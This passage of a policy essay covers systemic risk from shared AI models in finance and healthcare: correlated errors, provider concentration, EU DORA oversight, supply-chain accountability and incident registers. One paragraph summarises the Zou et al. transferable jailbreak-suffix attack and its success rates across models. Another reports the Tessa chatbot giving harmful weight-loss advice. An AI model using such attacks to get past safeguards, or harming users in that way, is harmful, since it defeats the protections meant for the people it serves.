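| Both models wrong | 1% of cases | 5% of cases |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | One-third of the time | 60% of the time |
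| Errors that nobody notices | 0.33% of cases | 3% of cases |

The 60% comes from Kim and colleagues, and the other figures are invented. If errors are independent, the check catches about 97% of the first model's mistakes. If errors are correlated, it catches 70%, which still makes it worth having, but it lets through nine times as many mistakes.

Some of the shared errors in the leaderboard results may come from the questions themselves. Multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong answer, and a few have a mistake in the answer key, which would make good models look wrong together. Errors can also become more correlated while joint mistakes become rarer. If two models each got 20% of questions wrong, including 8% that both got wrong, they would share two-fifths of their errors. If two better models each got 5% wrong, including 3% that both got wrong, they would share three-fifths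 of their errors, but joint mistakes would have fallen from 8% to 3% of questions. Both studies also cover only models from 2025 or earlier. The results are good evidence that using models from different developers does not guarantee different errors, but they do not show how often hospitals' or banks' systems fail together.

In finance, models that make similar mistakes could lead firms to make similar trades. Danielsson and Uthemann had earlier warned that banks with the same vendors may trade alike. In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, they add that different vendors' systems can also converge. Vendors often train on overlapping data for comparable objectives and may retrain at about the same time, so many systems could reach the same conclusion almost at once when news arrives. This would smooth out small fluctuations in calm markets but make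 extreme movements more likely, so a supervisor who watched only daily volatility might think the market had become safer.

A bank's examiner can check how accurate its lending model is and whether staff understand its limits, but can't tell from that bank's files whether other banks wrongly refuse the same applicants. Two banks that have never done business together can still use the same model. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that ordinary stress tests capture a flaw in a shared model poorly because they trace what banks owe each other.

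People also make the same mistakes as one another. Cecchetti and colleagues mention that risk managers learn from the same textbooks, and that the four largest suppliers of financial risk software already had more than half the market before AI came into use. It would therefore be useful to compare AI systems with the people or programs they replace, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues did so.

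### When one flaw works against everyone

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. In June 2026 the board itself issued a formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, which describes how the familiar problem of cyberattacks could become much worse.

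Almost all organisations use the same few operating systems and many of the same software components. A researcher who finds a flaw in one of them usually gives the software company about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. The models will probably also find many more flaws, so companies will have to fix more of them in less time.

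Banks normally test a software fix before they install it, because a bad fix can stop a payment system. If too many urgent fixes arrive together, a bank has to either leave some holes open to hackers or test less and risk outages. Many banks could face this choice in the same week, and the ESRB concludes that defensive efforts by single institutions "would be insufficient". It wants AI developers, software companies, volunteers who maintain open-source software, banks and authorities to coordinate their response.

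A bank's examiner can see how long the bank takes to install fixes, but has no power over a software company that is slow to write them. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls in December 2026 for European authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies. An examiner also can't tell from one bank's records that its weakest program is also the weakest at 40 other banks.

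AI models from different developers can share flaws. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used open models to find strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on other developers' private models. The strings worked on Google's PaLM 2 in 66% of tests but on Anthropic's Claude 2 in only about 2%. These rates are out of date because developers have since changed their defences. The experiment still shows that an attack can spread between developers without a common supplier, and that a different developer's model can sometimes resist it.

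### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them (Associated Press, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*), although together they looked like the disaster that the ESRB had warned about. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

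Coincidences like this are less surprising than they seem. Suppose organisations of this size have an average of one noticeable outage a week between them, and the outages are independent. The chance of five or more outages is about 0.4% in any particular week, but about 17% in at least one week of a year. The true rate may be quite different, but one bad week is not enough to show that the affected organisations share a weakness.

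There was one indirect connection with AI. Organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, and hurried fixes can cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. The ESRB had described the same choice for banks, although one case does not show that it was common.

An examiner who investigated only the NSA would have found a bad fix. To learn whether other organisations were having similar trouble, officials would need a record of the cause of every serious outage, in a common format. This record would also help them quickly rule out a connection between outages, before frightened customers or investors acted on a false one.

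### What central banks know

In a May 2024 article on AI in finance, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2024) wrote that risks might increase if financial firms used AI widely and its suppliers were concentrated. The ECB was more definite in the foreword to its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* (ECB, 2026), where it described "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" as already adding to operational risk.

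*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special study in the same issue, gives the reasons. It combines recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and other researchers' work, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The main finding for supervisors is that institutions can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks. If one bank uses a model to score borrowers and another uses the same model to detect fraud, their examiners would file the two systems under different headings, but one outage could stop both.

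Banks can also be exposed through their customers. A bank with no AI of its own may have lent heavily to companies that rely on the same AI provider. About 20% of EU businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. The number of exposed companies is growing quickly, but these figures don't measure how many of them depend on the same model.

Cecchetti and colleagues tried to work out which features of AI matter most for systemic risk in finance. They listed five sources of that risk, such as common exposures and services that are hard to replace, and judged which of 11 existing features of AI could make each source worse. Concentration among providers and the use of similar models each affect four of the five sources. Only the difficulty of monitoring AI affects all five. The checklist is based on judgement, and the researchers say it does not measure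 how severe the risks are, so a feature that affects two sources could be more dangerous than one that affects four.

The shortage of measurements is widespread. Early in 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments created after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders, asked its members how they monitor AI. Authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation sent 28 responses. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a large majority collected data on how much financial firms use AI, but they used different definitions of AI, and firms could usually choose whether to take part.

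Far fewer authorities collected the data they would need to assess a failure that hit many firms at once. Many asked whether firms used outside suppliers' AI, but only a few asked how important those systems were. Few collected data on whether AI was making firms' trades more alike. Without knowing how important a system is, an authority cannot distinguish 100 banks that use a model to draft emails from 100 that use it to approve payments. In 2025 financial firms seemed to make little use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in critical functions. This suggests an outage would have done limited damage then, but firms were already exploring new uses.

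In July 2026 Adrian, an official of the International Monetary Fund, recommended filling this gap. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) advises authorities to map AI dependencies across the whole system, set minimum resilience standards for the most important providers, and plan for outages that hit many institutions at once. In August FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers that the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the financial system. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey asked institutions and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

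Many authorities have now given similar warnings, but these are not fully independent, because the authorities read each other's work and lack much of the same data. Their agreement is a good reason to collect the missing data, but weaker evidence about what the data will show.

### Why insurers worry about correlated losses

Insurers have a financial stake in whether losses arrive together. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €1 million because of an AI fault, expects to pay €100 million a year. As with the ten hospitals, a shared model leaves that average unchanged but concentrates the losses in fewer years. If every customer's loss came from the same fault, the insurer would owe €10 billion in one year out of 100 and could go bankrupt.

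The Financial Times (2025) reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude certain AI liabilities. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI gave wrong information, but could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses at once.

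This is evidence of what insurers fear, but not of how likely it is. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions. Insurers may also exclude a risk because they have no record of past claims, or because courts have not yet decided who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Insurers also see only the losses they cover. Parametrix estimated that insurance would pay for 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion that large American companies lost in the CrowdStrike outage, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

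Insurers could help a supervisor. An insurer that covers 500 hospitals has a commercial reason to ask each one which model it uses, and can refuse to cover a hospital that does not answer. Insurers would no longer have that reason if they excluded all AI losses from their policies.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Extra capital can help a bank absorb losses from a supplier's outage, but it cannot restore the service. Cecchetti and colleagues think existing financial tools, with some adjustment, are probably sufficient for most risks from AI, but that concentrated providers and similar models may require changes beyond the current rules for banks. AI developers are not financial institutions, and most are outside the EU, so the EU's macroprudential authorities cannot regulate them.

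The EU already has a way round part of this problem. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, works in three steps:

1. Every financial firm keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and submits it to its supervisor.
2. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities combine the registers and designate suppliers as critical. They consider how much disruption a supplier's failure would cause, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.
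3. One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes.

The supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, supervisors can then order banks to stop using the service. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the overseer can also impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover.

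In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, which named 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle and SAP. The others were consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini, telephone companies such as Orange, data-centre owners such as Equinix, and suppliers of financial data or software such as Bloomberg. The list included no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral.

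Some of the 19 develop models, and others host them. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the overseer can inspect Amazon's arrangements for keeping the service running, but it would have much less influence over Anthropic's decision to change the model. DORA defines technology services broadly enough that the authorities could probably designate a developer that sold its models directly to banks. They update the list each year, so a developer might qualify once enough banks used its models for critical functions.

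The United Kingdom has a similar system, in which the Treasury designates critical third parties for financial regulators to oversee. According to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*, the system gives regulators direct oversight of providers whose disruption could affect many financial institutions. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2026) complained in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* that the Treasury had not designated any providers, and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers.

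Both systems combine the two levels of supervision. Officials need information from across the sector to identify the suppliers that matter, and then they supervise those suppliers individually. This is probably the most practical way yet to address outages at a common supplier, and it required only a legal duty to fill in a register, not a new theory of systemic risk.

DORA has gaps, though. Its registers list contracts, but a bank may not know which model is inside a program it bought. The ESRB warns that even a single institution has difficulty finding everywhere it uses AI. A supplier can also be reliable and secure and still give all its customers the same wrong answer, which an inspection of its data centres would not reveal. DORA also counts only financial customers. If most of Europe's hospitals depended on one AI developer and few banks did, the authorities would have no reason under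 DORA to designate it.

### The case for a few strong suppliers

There is a good case for concentration. A large provider can pay for an overnight security team and can fix a fault for every customer at once. A small hospital that runs its own model may take months to notice the same fault. A diversity of models can also make supervision harder. Cecchetti and colleagues accept that decentralised open models might reduce concentration but warn that these models could escape oversight and create exposures nobody can predict.

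Suppose ten hospitals run their own AI systems and each has ten hours of outages a year, at different times, for a total of 100 hospital-hours. If all ten instead used a better provider that failed for only two hours a year, the total would be 20, but they would all lose service at once. The shared provider is worse only if an hour without AI does more than five times as much harm to each hospital when all ten are down as when only one is. That might be true for emergency care, where hospitals need to send patients to each other, but it surely isn't for drafting letters.

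Diversity also costs money. A bank with two AI suppliers has to pay both, test both whenever either changes its model, and train its staff on both. If the second model is less accurate, the bank may make more mistakes in ordinary times to avoid a rare disaster. Cheaper switching would help. Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) records an industry speaker's suggestion that AI agents could make it easier to move between providers. But easy switching is less useful when everyone wants to move on the same day, unless the other providers have enough spare capacity.

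Supervisors may encourage concentration. Adrian advises them to avoid policies that implicitly favour a small group of approved providers. A cautious bank might prefer a supplier designated under DORA because officials inspect it, even though designation is not a mark of quality. The ESRB lists dependence on a few AI providers as a danger, but it also wants European institutions to have access to the newest frontier models so that they can defend themselves. Broader access would help smaller banks, which the ESRB fears may be the weakest link, but it would probably make the system more dependent on the same few developers.

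Officials still have reason to find out who depends on whom. If a few strong suppliers are the safer choice, their failures will be rarer but will affect more people, so officials need to know which suppliers those are and how strictly to supervise them. But the argument is a reason not to impose a general rule that every organisation must have several suppliers.

### A test that could settle the question

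Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that supervisors record which AI systems each part of a bank uses, how the vendors trained them and where the bank bought them. They also suggest building on an exercise the Bank of England completed in 2024, in which about 50 financial firms described what they would do in a sudden market shock. The Bank of England worked out the combined effect of their answers, then let the firms respond again. Some investment funds turned out to expect loans from banks that did not intend to lend.

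An authority could run the same kind of exercise for an AI outage. It would ask banks and hospitals which services they would lose, how soon, and where they would turn if their main model were unavailable for three days. It would add up the requests for backup, ask the other providers how much they could handle, and send the results back for a second round. If the backup providers could take nearly everyone, the firms' own supervisors could manage the risk by checking each plan. If they could take only a small share, as in the example with 20% spare capacity, checking individual plans would not solve the problem.

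Officials would need a different test for shared mistakes. They could take 1,000 past cases whose outcomes are known and give them to the systems that 20 hospitals use and to the staff of those hospitals. They would count how often at least half of the systems, or at least half of the staff, made the same error. If the systems shared errors no more often than the staff did, and those errors were no more serious, the similarity of the models would be a minor concern. The cases would have to be recent or secret so that developers could not have trained on them.

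To test readiness for attacks, the authority could announce an imaginary flaw in a common program and measure how long each organisation took to find all its copies. Even with a median of two days, if a tenth of the hospitals took two months, an attacker could concentrate on those.

These exercises would take up participants' time, and the authority would have to keep many details secret because the results would be useful to criminals. It could still publish the numbers that matter most for choosing between levels of supervision: how many critical services depend on each major provider, how much of the demand the backups could meet, and how often different systems made the same mistake.

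## Chains of developers, integrators and deployers

A supervisor that oversees individual firms would miss some faults even if only one hospital used the system, because several companies may have built it and the fault may lie in how their work fits together.

### One antibiotic tool, four organisations

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model. Another company fine-tunes it (trains it further) on doctors' notes. A software firm connects the fine-tuned model to hospital records and to a program that proposes antibiotics, and sells the product under its own name. A hospital then uses it.

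The fine-tuned model summarises each patient's record and lists allergies last. To save time, the software firm's program reads only the first 300 words of each summary. Neither choice is a mistake by itself. But if a patient has a long medical history, the program never reaches the allergies and may propose penicillin to someone allergic to it. If the hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, 5% of the summaries are too long and 10% of those patients have a serious drug allergy, the program will miss serious allergies in 50 patients a year.

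| Organisation | What it knows | What it can fix | Its main duty under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the general model | The model, for all customers at once | Give technical information to firms that build on the model |
| Fine-tuning company | Its medical data; the order of the summaries | The order | Usually to help the software firm, under a written agreement |
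| Software firm | The 300-word limit; the tools it added | The limit; the tests of the whole product | Assess and control the risks of the finished system, as its provider |
| Hospital | Its patients; whether doctors check the proposals | How staff use the tool, or whether they use it | Follow the instructions, have people oversee the tool and report serious incidents |

The developer and the fine-tuning company could test their own work thoroughly and never find this fault. The software firm could find it by testing the finished product on long records. An official who supervised only the software firm could insist on that test, so catching this fault does not require a sector-level supervisor.

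Supervision is harder when no supplier assembles the whole system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank on European regulation, describes a hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The fourth helps to allocate beds and plan discharges. The first vendor then releases an update that makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm's vendor tested it with the old scores, so the alarm may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. Each vendor can truthfully report that its own system passed its assessment, and only the hospital, which built none of the systems, knows how they fit together.

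### How far each organisation can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of an organisation's view of its supply chain the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the organisations one step beyond them. Assessing a system's risks requires knowing both how it was made and how people will use it, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both.

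The chain can also change from one use to the next. A camera system might use another company's facial recognition service only when it detects a face, and alert a third company only when it recognises the person. A list of suppliers the buyer made at the time of purchase could therefore be incomplete.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated organisation, such as a hospital, may not know about a risk in the AI it buys. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential. A supplier may also create a risk without realising it. Finally, the risk may come from a combination of several suppliers' work and appear only in use, as with the antibiotic tool.

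*Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model, but can see only the part it wrote. The fine-tuning company might tell the model to be brief, and the software firm might tell it to concentrate on infections. If the model then left the patient's kidney disease out of a summary, the hospital would see the summary but neither instruction.

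In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took a chatbot called Tessa offline after it gave people advice on losing weight, including how many calories to cut. University researchers had designed Tessa to choose from prewritten answers. Cass, the company that operated it, later added generative AI. The charity said Cass had not consulted it about the change, while Cass said the contract covered the upgrade.

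The researchers had tested a chatbot that could not improvise, and the charity did not know that it had since gained that ability. A supervisor of either organisation might have missed the danger by relying on the original tests. A simple rule requiring suppliers to warn customers before such a change and repeat the safety tests could have helped. But Cobbe and colleagues find that contracts often let large AI providers change their services at will and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use them.

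### Capability added after training

The companies further along the chain can also make a model more capable. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements that do not come from a better underlying model "non-model gains". They describe three main kinds:

- Inference gain comes from letting a model use more computation when it answers. With one such technique, a small Qwen model performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini.
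- Systems gain comes from what people build around a model. They may give it tools, fine-tune it for a narrow task, or add scaffolding, which is software that guides the model through a long task or coordinates several copies of it.
- Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data or a government's expertise in weapons.

Google's Big Sleep is an example of systems gain. It combined a language model with tools for reading and debugging code, and became the first AI agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Outside groups have since built similar systems. Building one is cheap compared with training a model, and others can copy the method once it is public.

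A developer testing a model before release may therefore underestimate what its customers' products can do. The developer can try out likely tools and scaffolding, but it can't anticipate every combination. It has even less chance of measuring asset gain, because it can't test a model with secret data it isn't allowed to see.

Goemans and colleagues do not want to regulate every app like a frontier model, because they think most products built on these models, such as language-learning apps, do not meaningfully extend what AI can do. But if a company's coding assistant is much more capable than the model inside it, they think the company should take on some of the risk management, with its own tests and safeguards. They acknowledge that officials would struggle to pick out such companies from the large number that build on AI models.

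Goemans and colleagues regard governing companies, the approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, as a foundation. A company's managers can consider its models, tools and uses together, and officials know whom to hold responsible. But this approach works less well for open-weight models and for chains in which responsibility is spread across many organisations. Licensing can also protect established companies from competition, and internal safety procedures can turn into paperwork. Goemans and colleagues therefore conclude that governing companies works best alongside more targeted rules, such as those for AI systems or for the cloud services that run them.

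Cloud companies could check who their customers are, scan a limited set of requests for misuse, or look for unusual surges in computation. A surge might mean that someone is using a model to search for software flaws, but it might also be ordinary heavy use. The paper considers a combination of these signals the most promising, but it lists serious obstacles, including privacy law, customers' contracts and cost, and says nobody has studied the feasibility in depth. The EU AI Act offers little help here because it barely covers the cloud and model platforms that host large numbers of models, according to an earlier paper by CERRE (2025).

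Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if other companies took on more responsibility. They do raise the best objection to their position, that the underlying model still limits what tools and scaffolding can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as cheaper models improve, more people will be able to build something dangerous, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models. The objection is a good reason to keep supervising developers closely, but it does not help an official who needs to know what a developer's customer has built.

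### When a customer becomes the provider

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as medical devices, on the system's provider. Under SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk.

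A company can become a provider without any technical change to the AI. In one of CERRE's examples, a firm uses a general-purpose chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and this new purpose makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the firm becomes a provider if HR staff only ask the chatbot to summarise CVs. It is even less clear if an AI agent starts ranking applicants by itself, because nobody has chosen to use it for that purpose.

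A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its purpose. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly in the original assessment, so that later updates will not require a new one. In the hospital with four linked systems, the vendor of the risk score had declared its update plan in advance, so the update would probably not count as substantial, even though it could make another vendor's alarm less reliable.

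Different rules decide when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 10²⁵. A company that fine-tunes the model on medical notes with 10²¹ operations uses a ten-thousandth of that, so it would not count as a model provider, though it would still be responsible for the finished medical product. The rule spares small companies a great deal of work, but it is a poor guide to danger because even a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

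When the Act was still a draft, Cobbe and colleagues warned that it could make customers responsible for training and testing done by other companies. These customers could never show that they complied, but might be tempted to pretend they did. The Act as adopted in 2024 partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to give the new provider information, technical access and other help, unless the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. Component suppliers should also help by written agreement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*.

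The exception lets a supplier avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. In March 2026, officials in the European Parliament provisionally agreed to seek a wider duty to cooperate, which would cover providers of general-purpose models and carry penalties (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*). This was a position for negotiations with member states, but it suggests that some legislators thought the existing duties were too weak.

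The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The antibiotic tool would probably fall under the later date. Until then, there will be little evidence of whether moving duties along the chain works.

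### Supervising AI where people use it

Some people would leave AI to the regulators that already oversee hospitals, banks and transport, rather than supervise developers or the AI industry as a whole. These regulators can recognise a dangerous prescription or an unfair loan, have legal powers over the organisations involved, and can act whether the cause is AI, other software or a person. But they may still supervise at the level of individual firms, as a health regulator does when it inspects hospitals one at a time.

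The investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how well a specialist body can trace responsibility. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with a self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests.

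An inspector who examined the car as Volvo sold it would have found working brakes. The board could establish what went wrong because it examined the car, both companies' technology, the operator and the state's rules together. But it investigated after someone had died, and it has no power to order companies to change.

Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise use-based rules for the burden they place on deployers. Texas bill HB 1709 would have required organisations that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to assess its effects regularly. A small deployer may know little about AI and usually can't inspect the model. Many deployers would also repeat the same work. If 500 hospitals each spent €20,000 assessing the same antibiotic tool, they would spend €10 million in total, and none of them could examine how the developer had trained the model. In 2025, Texas passed a much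 narrower law instead of HB 1709.

The reply is that the developer can't assess the hospital either, because it does not know whether a doctor checks every proposal or one tired doctor covers three wards at night. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same division under the EU AI Act. Model providers generally have more expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers better understand how people will use the product. The paper also warns that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who had little practical control.

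Each argument is right about a different part of the work. The software firm could test the antibiotic tool once and give the results to all 500 hospitals. Each hospital would then assess only its own staff, patients and procedures. Reed and colleagues similarly propose keeping the regulated user responsible while also holding suppliers to account according to their contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

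A health regulator would still need a way to reach suppliers. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that rules on uses were adequate when most AI systems did one job for a company that was easy to identify. General-purpose models are more like electricity, where governments regulate the power supply as well as the appliances. The comparison supports supervising developers as well as users, but it does not settle who should supervise the companies in between.

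### Would a register reveal the chain?

Hadfield proposes registers of frontier models. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and data they used, where the data came from, how they tested the model and what they knew about its abilities and risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, as employers check that a new employee has permission to work. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration and quickly stop businesses from using the model.

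A separate register would cover AI agents that make contracts or take other actions with little supervision. One version would link each agent to a person or company legally responsible for it, so a hospital would know whom to sue if an agent ordered the wrong medicine.

Neither register, as Hadfield describes them, would let an official trace the antibiotic tool from the hospital back to the developer. The model register would contain the developer's original model, but the fine-tuned version might fall outside the definition of a frontier model. A buyer's check would confirm that the model was registered, but would not necessarily record who had bought it. The agent register would identify somebody to hold responsible, but not the fine-tuning company or the 300-word limit. It is also unclear whether a business would have to check an open-weight model it downloaded for internal use.

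*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more detailed register that would list who controls each layer of a system, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it does. Whoever controlled a layer could then be liable when it failed. The register would identify every company behind the antibiotic tool, but it would be less useful for deciding who was at fault, because the summary and the 300-word limit both worked as intended.

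To reveal the chain, every entry would have to name the product's direct suppliers and the version of each component, and companies would have to update it after each change. Three links connect the hospital to the developer. If each link independently has a 90% chance of being recorded correctly, the whole chain will be traceable 73% of the time. At 70% per link, that falls to 34%. Adapted open-weight models would be especially difficult to trace, since their public records often disappear after a step or two. Public documents omit private deals, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge, so they can't replace a register.

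An official investigating one incident may not need a register. The official can ask the hospital for its supplier's name, ask that supplier for the next name, and so on up to the developer, provided the law gives access to each company. A register is more useful when officials learn that a fine-tuned model is faulty and need to find, within hours, every hospital that uses it. They would also need that list before suspending a model, because the suspension could interrupt care.

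### What incident records would have to show

Existing incident data cannot show how often a combination of companies causes harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. They used language models to identify which company provided each system and which deployed it, then compared 1,901 incidents with companies' reports to American investors. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of those 1,901 incidents.

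Companies had warned investors of the relevant kind of risk before 58% of the incidents in which they had provided the AI system, but before only 24% of those in which they had just deployed one. Deployers may know less about the risks or may consider them too small to matter to investors, but the data don't show which explanation is correct.

The main analysis left out companies that supplied only a component, such as the model inside another firm's product. When Allmendinger and colleagues included them, they could match another 53 incidents to companies' reports. This figure covers only incidents that a supplier's reports newly brought into the analysis, so it is not a count of incidents in which several firms shared responsibility. News stories also often do not mention suppliers. Of the 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse in the databases, 1,706 had no named company that had provided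 or deployed the AI.

Better records would have to come from investigators who can demand documents from every company in a chain, as transport investigators can after a crash. For each serious incident, they would record the companies involved, the version of each component and any recent changes. They would also record which organisation could have found the fault beforehand, what information it had, and what its suppliers or customers had failed to tell it.

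Suppose investigators examined 100 serious incidents in hospitals. If in 80 cases one company could have found the fault by testing its own product, better supervision of individual firms would prevent most of the harm. If in 80 cases a company could have found the fault only with information its supplier had withheld, a stronger duty to share information might be enough. If in 80 cases no company could have found the fault even with that information, because the danger appeared only when several organisations' systems operated together, somebody would need the authority to test them together.

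The investigators should choose incidents at random from all the serious ones, since the cases that reach the news probably involve unusually large companies or unusually simple stories. They should also examine near misses. If a pharmacist notices the allergy and stops the penicillin, nobody is hurt, but the investigators would still learn about the 300-word limit from the record before it harmed the next patient.

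## What happened when financial supervisors switched between firms and sectors

Financial supervisors have switched between supervising individual firms and supervising whole sectors, meaning parts of finance such as insurance. International insurance supervisors stopped naming dangerous companies and began to monitor the whole industry. In the United States, a council of regulators has changed its approach under each of the last three administrations. Both cases are limited as evidence, because officials chose when to switch and no insurance crisis has yet tested the insurance supervisors' new approach.

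### The end of the insurers' list

In 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its first list of "global systemically important insurers", whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) supplied the scoring method. Only insurers on the list faced extra requirements.

The FSB updated the list each year until 2016, then named no firms in 2017 or 2018 while the IAIS worked on a replacement. The IAIS adopted that replacement, the Holistic Framework, in November 2019, and the FSB suspended the list from the start of 2020. In December 2022, the FSB ended the yearly list but promised to review the decision in three years and left open bringing back an updated version (FSB, 2022). It completed the review in November 2025 and reaffirmed the decision.

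Supervisors objected to the list because it was all or nothing. According to Asia Insurance Review, the change was meant to apply measures in proportion to the activities that can make insurance dangerous, wherever in the sector they occur. Suppose 100 insurers each hold €1 billion of risky loans and all try to sell them in the same bad month. Together they could do as much damage as one insurer selling €100 billion of them, but none would be big enough to be listed.

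### Firm-level data without the list

The Holistic Framework has three parts. The first is a set of supervisory measures, including planning for an insurer's failure and powers to intervene when a risk appears. The second is the Global Monitoring Exercise, a yearly search for risks that are building up. In the third, the IAIS checks whether countries have put the measures into practice.

The monitoring exercise covers both individual insurers and the whole sector. According to the IAIS's *Global Insurance Market Report 2025* (2025), it collects detailed data from 57 of the largest international insurance groups. National supervisors also send totals for their own markets, which cover more than 90% of the world's insurance premiums. The supervisors then discuss the results and consider how to respond, according to BusinessDay's *supervisors adopt global frameworks for supervision of internationally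 active insurers*.

The exercise needs both the total and the individual returns. In the risky-loan example, supervisors would use the total to see that insurers were buying more of the loans, and the individual returns to see which insurers held them.

Supervisors continued to score individual companies. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted in *IAIS Adopts Global Frameworks for Insurance Supervision* that the IAIS would keep using risk factors similar to those behind the old list. The FSB can still publicly declare an insurer systemically important. It also publishes a separate annual list of insurers for which national authorities plan how to handle a failure. The main change was that a high score no longer automatically brings a fixed set of extra requirements.

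The IAIS is a voluntary association and cannot give orders to insurers. If it finds a problem, a national supervisor has to act, usually by directing individual companies. The new system therefore relies on firm-level supervision both for much of its information and for any remedy.

An AI authority could copy this division of labour. It could collect detailed returns from the largest developers and model hosts, and ask health and banking regulators for the total number of hospitals and banks that rely on each. This would spare small deployers most of the paperwork. But the regulators would have to name the supplier for each total, or officials could not match the totals with the developers' returns.

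### Was the new framework better?

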